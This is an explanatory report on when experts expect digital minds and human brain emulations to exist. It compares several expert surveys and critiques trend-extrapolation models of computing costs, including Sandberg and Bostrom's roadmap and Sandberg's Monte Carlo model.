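# Long-run forecasts of digital minds and the limits of extrapolating technological trends

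## What is a digital mind, and what does a forecast of one claim?

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. Something has subjective experience if it feels like something to be it. A headache feels like something to the person who has it, for example, while a stone presumably feels nothing. Nobody has shown that any computer has subjective experience, but researchers have forecast when the first one will, with dates ranging from this decade into the 22nd century. Many of these dates come from extrapolation, which means extending a pattern in past data beyond the last data point. For example, a forecaster might observe that a dollar has bought more computing power each year and extend that trend to estimate when it will buy as much as a mind might need.

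The definition depends on consciousness, not intelligence. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, treats intelligence as what a system can do and consciousness as what, if anything, it feels like to be that system. A program could therefore outdo every human physicist without being a digital mind, while a computer with the inner life of a mouse would be one. Some forecasters use a stricter definition. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts and told them to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to gain or suffer, which excludes the mouse-like computer. A stricter definition can make the date of the first digital mind later but not earlier, so two published dates may differ because of the definition alone.

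### Two routes

One route to a digital mind is artificial intelligence. Machine-learning systems learn their abilities from data or trial and error, and a sufficiently complex one might come to have experiences, perhaps without anyone intending it.

The other route is to copy a brain. A whole brain emulation (or emulation) is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning a brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware.

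Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish emulation from simulation. If x(t) is a brain's state at time t and I is its input, the state changes by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another rule g turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its state also changes by f, up to a relabelling of the states. Under a strict reading of this definition, no program could emulate a brain, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until copy and original diverge. They therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's error must stay below the brain's own noise.

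According to the roadmap, builders could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, provided they had an inventory of its parts and the local rules by which the parts affect one another. The plan depends on scale separation, which means that at some level of detail, coarser than atoms, finer details no longer affect what happens at larger scales. If brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside small compartments of each cell.

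A date for brain emulation is a date for a digital mind only if we add the premise that a good enough copy of a brain would feel something. Sandberg and Bostrom list levels of achievement in emulation, from a parts list up to an "individual brain emulation", whose activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other. A further level, "mind emulation", requires that the model really have experiences, and they explicitly leave that level unexamined. Caviola and Saad's participants mostly found the premise plausible. They rated brain simulations the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, though they expected machine learning to produce such a system first.

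### Three claims inside one date

To forecast that the first digital mind will exist by 2050 is to claim that digital minds are possible, that someone will build one, and that this will happen by 2050. A person can accept the first claim and doubt the other two. Caviola and Saad asked participants about each claim separately, and the median probability was 90 per cent that digital minds are possible, 73 per cent that one will ever exist, and 50 per cent that one will exist by 2050. To explain why a digital mind might be possible but never exist, participants mentioned a catastrophe that ends the work early, regulation, a deliberate decision not to create beings to whom humans would owe something, and a lack of incentive. These reasons have little to do with consciousness.

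The word "possible" is also ambiguous, as one participant complained. Something can be possible because its description contains no contradiction, yet still be ruled out by the laws of nature. Only possibility under the laws of nature is relevant to forecasting a date.

A forecast that gives only a single year leaves out the probability that a digital mind will ever exist. The probability that one will exist by a given year rises as the year gets later, but it can never exceed the probability that one will ever exist. Someone who puts that limit at 40 per cent therefore cannot name a year by which a digital mind is more likely than not to exist. Eight of the 66 people who answered Caviola and Saad's question put the probability of one ever existing below 50 per cent.

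### Are digital minds possible?

The main reason for thinking so is that experience seems to depend on how a system is organised, whatever its material. David Chalmers (1995) defends this in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* with a thought experiment. He imagines replacing the neurons in a person's brain, one at a time, with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Every signal still has its old effect, so the person behaves as before throughout. If the final, all-silicon system felt nothing, experience must have either vanished at a single step or faded along the way. If it vanished at a single step, swapping one neuron and its chip back and forth would switch a whole field of consciousness on and off. If it faded, someone halfway through would be rational, attentive and functioning normally, yet mistaken about nearly everything he feels. At a basketball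 game, for example, he might exclaim at the bright red uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes that experience would survive the replacement, though he offers this as a plausibility argument and not as conclusive proof.

The main reason to doubt that a digital mind would have experiences is that experience may need a living body or something close to one. Seth defends this view, called biological naturalism, partly by pointing out that nothing gets wet when a computer simulates a rainstorm. Simulating a brain would guarantee experience only if computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. He also doubts that anyone could make Chalmers's chips. Many neurons use nitric oxide for signalling, and it diffuses freely through cell membranes. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's argument that a silicon substitute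 would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Some neurons also fire to prevent a buildup of damaging oxygen compounds, which ties their signals to their metabolism. If a brain with silicon replacements would therefore behave differently, it doesn't follow that its experience would stay the same. Seth proposes that experience arises from the work an organism does to regulate itself and stay alive. He considers a conscious artefact unlikely on AI's current path, but he does not rule one out and thinks it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

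Seth's nitric oxide objection is about detail, and a software model could in principle track the gas with more computing, even if the amount needed turns out to be absurd. Adding detail would not answer his point about the rainstorm. Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it establishes less than a forecaster might want. It says that any system with the right organisation has the experience, but Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only neurons, glia and the like to have that organisation.

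Computational functionalism is the view that the right computations suffice for consciousness. Deciding whether it is true would not settle whether ordinary computers could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a person can accept the view and still deny that machines with today's standard chip designs could be conscious, or reject it and accept that they could. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), computational functionalism has dominated recent decades, but biological naturalism has been gaining ground. The same paper treats the two as less opposed than they look, since biology may show which kinds of information processing matter. So faster computers and sharper brain scans may bring a candidate system closer, but they hardly change the probability that digital minds are possible.

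### Why the forecast is hard to score

A forecast of the first digital mind is harder to check than a forecast of rain, because nobody has agreed what to look for. Behaviour is weak evidence, since a language model (an AI system trained on vast amounts of human writing to produce text) will talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how widely informed judgements about consciousness can differ. Their model describes a system at five levels, from its outward behaviour through its computations and physical causal structure to its life as an organism in an environment. The user estimates how likely each level is to be the one that matters for consciousness and how well the system does on the signs of consciousness at that level. The model combines these answers into one probability. For current language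 models, the result runs from below 0.01 to about 0.8. This range shows how much the result depends on the user's assumptions, and Chandaria and colleagues warn against reading it as a measured range for the probability of consciousness. That dependence makes forecasts of digital minds hard to score. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 4.5 per cent that a digital mind would exist by 2025. That year has passed, and there is still no accepted way to tell whether one did.

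Emulation offers more to check, because a researcher can compare the model's behaviour with the animal's, and its internal activity with recordings from the living brain. Biologists have long had the complete connectome (the map of neurons and the connections between them) of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, but nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information, and proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole worm's activity as it behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest checking the scanning process by generating an artificial network with known wiring, making virtual slices of it, and seeing whether the reconstruction software recovers that wiring.

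Even here the scorer needs a threshold. Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, says the field has no consensus on what "good enough" means. But people could set a threshold in advance and then test whether a model meets it, which they cannot yet do for experience.

Even if an emulation passed every check, it would still be uncertain whether it was conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom think apparent success would be persuasive evidence that different materials can support the same mental states. It would also contradict any prediction that a silicon copy must behave differently from the original. But it would do little to answer the objection that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet, because a faithful copy of a person will insist that it is conscious whether it is or not.

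### The vocabulary of forecasts

Most of these extrapolations assume exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. A quantity that grows this way has a fixed doubling time, so it takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000. If the doubling time is D, an N-fold increase takes D × log₂N. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the processing power a dollar buys in ordinary computers rose tenfold every 6.4 years, or about 43 per cent a year, with a doubling time of 1.9 years. Suppose an emulation needs 1,000 times the processing power that a given budget buys today. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the wait is about 19 years. On the faster trend they found for supercomputers, tenfold every 3.7 years, the wait is about 11 years. This calculation assumes that the percentage stays constant, but growth can also slow towards a ceiling or speed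 up. The result is a date for affordable hardware and does not cover the scan, the software or the experience.

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A prediction made in 2025 about 2050 has a horizon of 25 years.

"Median forecast" can mean the middle answer in a group, or the date by which a single forecaster gives the event a 50 per cent chance. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the middle answer for the chance by 2050 was 50 per cent, so at least half of those who answered put their own median date at 2050 or earlier.

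Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20 per cent chance, about one in five will happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. The first digital mind can arrive only once, so readers have to judge a forecaster's calibration from their forecasts on other questions.

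A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming something else is true. An unconditional forecast allows for every way the event might fail to happen. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that digital minds are possible, and a 50 per cent chance that they will exist by 2060 if they are possible, has a conditional forecast of 50 per cent and an unconditional forecast of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. Both figures accurately describe that person's view, and a headline could report either.

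Caviola and Saad's timing question was unconditional, and a good number of participants lowered their answers because a catastrophe might come first. For many later questions, such as how fast the population of digital minds would grow, participants had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. One respondent noted that digital minds are presumably easy to make in such a world, so the assumption raises the growth estimates.

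Dates for emulation are often conditional too, but less visibly. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate the earliest year in which a given budget could buy enough computing if Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer hardware, continues unchanged. They conclude that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if models of the electrical activity within neurons are detailed enough. Quoting the year without both conditions turns their conditional estimate into an unconditional forecast.

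## When do experts expect digital minds?

Three surveys from 2024 and 2025 asked when respondents expected a digital mind or something close to one. The median answer was about 2050 in two of them. In the third, neuroscientists gave a median date of 2125 for emulating a human brain. Most of that gap comes from differences in who the respondents were and what they were asked to imagine.

### Specialists in digital minds and neighbouring fields

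Caviola and Saad ran their survey in February and March 2025. Very few people specialise in digital minds, so the researchers approached digital-minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations, professional contacts, and people who had published on consciousness or AI welfare. Of the 67 who took part, 18 were digital-minds researchers, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and seven were professional forecasters. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. The median participant took 68 minutes, and many wrote out their reasons.

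The median probability that participants gave for a digital mind existing by 2025 was 4.5 per cent, rising to 20 per cent for 2030, 40 per cent for 2040, 50 per cent for 2050 and 65 per cent for 2100. The figure for 2100 is close to the 73 per cent they gave for a digital mind ever existing.

Caviola and Saad set their human-level threshold because people disagree about how to treat huge populations of artificial minds that can each suffer only slightly. This threshold probably lowered participants' estimates. One participant pointed out that if love and friendship are part of what makes a life go well, AI systems might not reach human-level capacity until long after they first feel something.

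The medians rise by 20 points in the 2030s but by only 15 in the whole second half of the century. One participant expected the probability to climb quickly at first because many obstacles to digital minds will soon be overcome. If digital minds still don't exist after that, the participant reasoned, the remaining obstacles are probably hard ones that will last another 15 to 25 years, although 50 years might be enough to overcome nearly all of them.

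Another participant described a much rougher method. For 2030, this person used a figure of 0.1 per cent from the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who had offered it as a deliberately cautious minimum and thought the real chance was much higher. For 2100, the participant took the probability that a digital mind will ever exist and lowered it slightly.

The overall median for 2040 combines groups whose medians differed widely. The median was 50.5 per cent among digital-minds researchers, 50 per cent among AI experts, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so replacing one might have changed their median considerably. The differences matter even without the forecasters, because 36 of the 67 participants came from the two groups with the highest medians. If Caviola and Saad had recruited twice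 as many philosophers and half as many AI experts, the overall median for 2040 would probably have been lower.

Participants also guessed the median answer for 2040 within their own group, and their pay depended partly on how close they came. The AI experts' average guess was 32 per cent, 18 points too low. The forecasters' was about 30 per cent, twice their group's actual median. Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations for the low guesses. Participants may have thought they knew something their peers didn't, or people who expect digital minds soon may keep quiet about it at work. Participants may also have failed to allow for the kind of people who agree to take such a survey.

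Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Most participants reported some connection to communities that take the subject seriously, such as AI safety, the online forum LessWrong, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People who already worry about digital minds may seek out these communities, or the communities may act as an echo chamber. People who study the question closely may also come to expect digital minds sooner because the arguments are good. If so, the sample's skew would be a reason to trust its answers more.

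### AI researchers and the American public

One way to check for this bias is to ask people with no special interest in the subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. The researchers had all published in 2022 at leading machine-learning conferences or in a leading journal. Their invitation said only that the survey was about AI, so an interest in machine consciousness could not have led them to open it. Even so, only 6.2 per cent of the 9,407 researchers who received the email took part.

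Dreksler and colleagues also asked about subjective experience but set no human-level threshold. Their questions covered AI systems and did not explicitly include brain emulations.

Each respondent saw one of two versions of the forecasting questions. In the first, they gave a probability for each of three fixed years. The median AI researcher gave 1 per cent for 2024, 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent. Individual answers varied widely. For 2100, a quarter of the researchers gave 30 per cent or less and another quarter gave 95 per cent or more.

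In the second version, respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Both groups gave medians of 2030 for a 10 per cent chance and 2050 for a 50 per cent chance. For 90 per cent, the median was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public.

The two versions produced different forecasts for the later part of the century. Researchers who saw fixed years put the chance by 2100 at 70 per cent, while those who saw fixed probabilities put it at 90 per cent. The public's answers differ even more, with 60 per cent by 2100 in one version and 90 per cent by 2075 in the other. One likely cause is that the second version required respondents to enter a year in a text box, with no way to answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25 per cent chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. Someone who believes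 that cannot coherently name a year by which the chance reaches 90 per cent.

Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made the dates earlier and less reliable. They also excluded answers of 9999 or later, and some of those respondents may have meant "never". When they fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the versions, but that test compared only the dates for a 50 per cent chance.

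An earlier question may also have influenced the dates. Before seeing either version, respondents had answered a question about when AI systems would have various mental capacities, with the choices 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". When they later named a year for a 50 per cent chance of subjective experience, the middle half of the answers in both groups ran from 2034 to 2100, the two future years in the earlier question. But those years are also natural choices for anyone thinking in 2024 about "ten years from now" or "the end of the century", so the earlier question's influence is only a suspicion.

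Caviola and Saad call their results remarkably similar to those of the AI researchers. The specialists they surveyed put the probability of digital minds at 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040 and 65 per cent by 2100, while the AI researchers gave 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. This suggests that selection bias alone did not produce the specialists' estimates. But the specialists answered a stricter question, which counted only minds with human-level capacity for welfare. If both groups had answered the same question, the specialists might well have been more confident than the AI researchers.

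The AI experts in Caviola and Saad's survey guessed poorly about one another, which supports the same conclusion. They guessed 32 per cent for their own group in 2040. A straight line from the AI researchers' 25 per cent in 2034 to their 70 per cent in 2100 gives about 29 per cent in 2040, so the guess would have been nearly right for AI researchers in general. That would be expected if the experts had the whole field in mind and forgot how unusual their own group was.

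Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the researchers' median forecasts and the public's. Technical knowledge therefore seems to have made little difference to the dates, and it may not help much in predicting when an AI system will feel something. Respondents in both groups rated their confidence in their forecasts at about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Dreksler and colleagues advise treating the forecasts as evidence about current attitudes more than as predictions of technology.

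### Neuroscientists on brain emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, mainly about how the brain stores long-term memories, but also about when a brain emulation would exist. Of the respondents, 33 were specialists in engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 279 came from the abstract lists of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rates were 12.1 and 7.3 per cent respectively, and 230 people finished the questionnaire. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people are unlikely to have responded out of enthusiasm for emulation.

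To count as an emulation, a digital copy had to behave indistinguishably from the original brain, whether or not it felt anything. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each of three species. These were the medians:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
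| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are less precise than they look. Respondents had to choose the nearest option from a list that went up in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". The median of 2125 could therefore represent any date from about 2110 to 2137, and someone who expected emulation in 2300 had to choose either 2200 or "Never".

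Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues included "Never" in their list of answers, which avoids the problem with the text box. But the dates respondents chose are hard to reconcile with their answers to another question. Respondents gave a median probability of 62 per cent that a complete structural map of an animal's brain and detailed electrical recordings from its cells would be enough, even in theory, to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median fell to 40 per cent if the recordings came only from other members of the species. Yet the median respondent was 90 per cent confident of a human emulation by 2200. Some respondents may have expected future scientists to have better information than the question allowed. Others probably set aside their doubts about whether emulation is possible once they had to pick a year.

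Respondents also disagreed about what an emulation would have to copy. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly, not of finer molecular detail. But when asked what a scientist would need to measure to read a memory from a preserved brain, a majority included the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. A copy that tracks molecules needs far more scanning and computing than one that tracks only connections, so two neuroscientists could give different dates even if they agreed about how fast technology will improve.

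### What AGI has to do with it

Many of Caviola and Saad's participants based their dates on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this survey meant an AI system that can do nearly every economically valuable task at least as well as a human. The median probability that the first digital mind would come before AGI was 27.5 per cent. Answers formed two clusters, the larger near zero and the other around 50 per cent.

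Participants who expected AGI first pointed out that companies have stronger incentives to build a system that can do every job than one that can feel. Work may not require experience, and AGI could make digital minds much easier to build. Some participants argued instead that a digital mind might need less intelligence than AGI does, or that general intelligence requires emotions, in which case systems less advanced than AGI might already have them.

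One participant wrote that before language models, people expected digital minds to come before AGI, and now they expect the reverse, but it isn't clear that they have a good reason for the change. AI systems gained abilities gradually, and at each step people may have assumed that consciousness required something more. Caviola and Saad add that participants may have been more confident about when AGI would arrive than about when a digital mind would. The participants' answers are therefore weak evidence that a digital mind has to come after AGI.

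The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent dates for AGI. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it does.

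The institute's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be commercially available and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same publication uses a different standard, which is beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

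The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so it is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. If the chance rises steadily between the dates the institute reports, it would reach 50 per cent only in the late 2050s.

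The question is also about what the panel will believe, which may differ from what AI can do. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the Effective Altruism Forum writer titotal argued that panellists had probably misread an earlier question because it was long and complex. titotal recommended asking directly about AI progress, so that readers could distinguish panellists' views of AI from their views of the panel. The institute revised its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

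There is some evidence that the panel may underestimate the pace of progress. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. But this is one benchmark over a few months, and it is little evidence of whether 2050 is too late a forecast for a system that can do nearly every office job.

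Caviola and Saad's result looks early given the panel's dates for AGI and the expectation that digital minds will follow it. Together, these would probably put the first digital mind after 2050, but Caviola and Saad's participants gave it a 50 per cent chance by then. Many of them presumably expected AGI sooner than the panel does, and several said so in their comments.

### Why the dates are decades apart

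| Survey | Respondents | What would have to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and Saad | 67 specialists, early 2025 | A computer system with experience and human-level capacity for welfare | 2050 |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 582 AI researchers, May 2024 | An AI system with any subjective experience | 2050 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 312 neuroscientists, late 2024 | A digital copy of a human brain that behaves like the original | 2125 |
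| Forecasting Research Institute | AI expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, in the judgement of most of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |

Most of Caviola and Saad's participants did not expect the first digital mind to be a copy of a brain, so they could accept the neuroscientists' date for a human emulation and hardly change their own forecasts. They gave a median probability of 50 per cent to the first digital mind being a machine-learning system, 15 per cent to a brain simulation and 10 per cent to something else, such as a computer with brain-like hardware. The median for no digital mind ever existing was 20 per cent. In their comments, participants explained that they favoured machine learning because such systems already exist and attract most of the money, whereas large brain-simulation projects have fallen short of their goals.

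The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether a machine-learning system could feel anything. The participants' median probability that some system could have experiences in principle was 70 per cent for machine learning and 88 per cent for brain simulation. The forecasts about AI are irrelevant to someone who thinks that only a copy of a brain could be conscious. The emulation dates are the relevant ones on that view, with some added doubt about whether the copy would feel anything, but they matter little if machine learning is enough.

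The choice of species also accounts for much of the gap. Under the broad definition of a digital mind, an emulated mouse would count if it had experiences. The neuroscientists' median date for a mouse was 2065, 15 years after the AI researchers' 2050. If worms have experiences too, the neuroscientists' first date is 2045 and the gap disappears. Caviola and Saad's threshold would probably exclude both animals, so the human date is the fairest one to compare with their survey.

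Respondents may also have made different assumptions about how much AI would help research. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought that advanced AI could speed up brain emulation. A neuroscientist who imagined laboratories working much as they do now would give a later date than one who imagined AGI running the experiments.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the respondents' professions. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists when somebody would emulate a human brain, while Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers when an AI system would become conscious. The neuroscientists may be more cautious, or they may have been asked about something harder to achieve. The best available comparison is within Caviola and Saad's survey, where everyone answered the same question. The philosophers and other academics gave estimates for 2040 that were 15 points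 lower than the AI experts' estimates, so profession or background probably matters. A survey that asked neuroscientists and AI researchers both questions would be a much better test.

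## How is a date for brain emulation calculated from trends?

The neuroscientists whose median date for a human emulation was 2125 relied on judgement. Forecasters can also calculate a date by estimating how much computing an emulation needs and extending the trend in computing prices to the year when somebody could afford that much. Sandberg and Bostrom did this in their 2008 roadmap. In 2014, Sandberg built a model that also allowed for the time needed for brain scanning and neuroscience.

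### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a computer might model a brain. The coarsest levels treat whole brain regions as single units. At the spiking-network level, the model tracks which neurons connect, when each fires and the state of each connection. The electrophysiology level adds ion channels and electrical currents in small compartments of each neuron, and the metabolome level adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Finer levels add proteins and eventually the position of every molecule.

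The computing demand at a given level of detail is the number of things the model tracks, multiplied by the operations needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. At the metabolome level this is 10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴, or 10²⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). The estimated date is the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much computing. It is calculated twice, using the slower price trend for ordinary computers and the faster one for supercomputers. Memory is dated separately.

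| Level of detail | Demand (FLOPS) | Processing, slower trend | Processing, faster trend | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2019 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2029 |
| Protein concentrations | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 | 2034 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 | 2038 |
| Location of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 | 2043 |
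| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 | 2069 |

The first three rows cover the range that most participants at the roadmap's workshop thought necessary. Even within that range, the processing dates run from 2019 to 2087. (The eleventh level, quantum interactions, has no date.)

The formula behind the processing dates is

year = t₀ + T × log₁₀(C / (B × P₀)),

where C is the demand, B is the budget, P₀ is the FLOPS a dollar buys in the starting year t₀, and T is the number of years a tenfold improvement takes. In 2007 a dollar bought about 2.33 million FLOPS in an ordinary computer, so $1 million bought 2.33 × 10¹². The spiking level needs about 430,000 times as much, which is 5.6 tenfold steps. At just under 6.4 years a step, that takes almost 36 years and gives 2042.

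A budget of $1 billion would bring the slower dates forward by 19 years. All the dates assume an emulation that runs as fast as a living brain, and a slower one would need proportionally less computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2005 simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that had as many neurons and connections as a human brain. It ran on 27 processors and took about 49 days to compute each second of activity. Its connections were random, so it was not a copy of any person's brain.

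The faster dates don't match their stated budget of $1 million. In 2008 the top supercomputer, Roadrunner, delivered about 10¹⁵ FLOPS and cost about $100 million, so $1 million bought about 10¹³ FLOPS. Getting from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ takes five tenfold steps, or 18.5 years at 3.7 years a step, which gives 2026. Sandberg and Bostrom's date of 2019 follows only if the calculation starts from Roadrunner's full 10¹⁵ FLOPS. Their faster column therefore corresponds to a budget of roughly $100 million, and its dates are about seven years too early for $1 million. Sandberg and Bostrom also subtract 11 years from this column for a $1 billion project, which implies that $1 billion could have bought the equivalent of a thousand Roadrunners in 2008, rather than about ten.

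One problem with the rate of 3.7 years is that Sandberg and Bostrom measured it from the performance of the world's largest supercomputers, using a list that doesn't include prices. If buyers of these machines spend more over time, performance will grow faster than performance per dollar.

Their conclusion that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century, if an electrophysiological model is detailed enough, therefore depends on either the faster trend or a very large budget. On the slower trend, enough computing would cost $1 billion in 2049 and $1 million in 2068.

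### How far each assumption moves the date

Emulating a brain at the metabolome level instead of the spiking level raises the computing required from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS, a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the extra wait is 35 years. The wait is about 46 years if the doubling time is two years, and 70 years if it is three.

A tenfold change in the demand or the budget matters much less, because it is only 3.3 doublings. It moves the date by five years if the doubling time is 18 months and by ten if it is three years. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore conclude that they don't need exact counts of neurons and synapses. A small error in their table matters little for the same reason. The entries for the spiking level (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10¹⁹, not the printed 10¹⁸. Correcting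 this would delay the date by four to six years.

Other choices affect the date far more. An appendix to the roadmap estimates that 10¹⁵ compartments running standard equations for ion channels would need 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. The main table lists the same number of compartments at the electrophysiology level but gives 10²² FLOPS, mainly because it multiplies by 10,000 updates a second and the appendix does not. This difference shifts the date by about 25 years on the slower trend. Estimates by other researchers are even further apart. Scaling up from the retina's computing gives as little as 10¹² operations per second for the whole brain, while treating the protein tubes inside cells as tiny switches gives 10²⁸. This gap shifts the date by about a century on the slower trend.

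An error in the growth rate also matters more for later dates, because it accumulates with every doubling. For ordinary computers, Sandberg and Bostrom think a tenfold improvement in instructions per second per dollar could take 3.5 to 8.7 years. With those limits, their formula gives 2029 to 2062 for the spiking level and 2057 to 2131 for the metabolome level.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Affordable computing is only one of the things an emulation needs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include the others. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, calculates a result, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. Sandberg ran his 100,000 times. Each run has six steps:

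1. Draw the level of detail from a bell curve centred near electrophysiology, and look up the computing it demands.
2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a random sample from historical data on computing prices, fit an S-shaped curve to it, and find the first year in which the budget buys enough computing. In some runs the curve levels off too soon and that year never comes.
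4. Draw the year in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins, with every year in the next 30 equally likely. Then add the time the work takes, drawn from a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years.
5. Starting from the same year, draw the time it takes neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This curve is much broader, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
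6. Take the latest of the three dates, for computing, scanning and neuroscience. That is the date of the first emulation.

People quote different results from this model because Sandberg revised it. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 used price data from the economist William Nordhaus, and version 1.2 switched to data from Koh and Magee. In an appendix to version 1.2, Sandberg also tries a pure exponential instead of the S-shaped curve.

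| Version | 25% of successes by | 50% by | 75% by | Runs in which computing never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 (Nordhaus data) | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| 1.2 (Koh and Magee data) | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| 1.2, appendix (pure exponential) | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The dates in each row cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. In the main results of version 1.2, 80 per cent of runs succeed, half of them by 2064, so the overall chance of emulation by that year is 40 per cent. The chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2072, if successes are spread evenly between 2064 and 2080. With the Nordhaus data, the chance never reaches 50 per cent, because only 49 per cent of runs succeed. Sandberg warns against treating the failure rate as a serious estimate of whether emulation will happen. The model also assumes that brains are computable and that a scan can capture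 what matters.

In version 1.2, computing was the bottleneck, meaning the last of the three to arrive, in 56 per cent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Switching to the Nordhaus price data made neuroscience the most common bottleneck, at 51 per cent.

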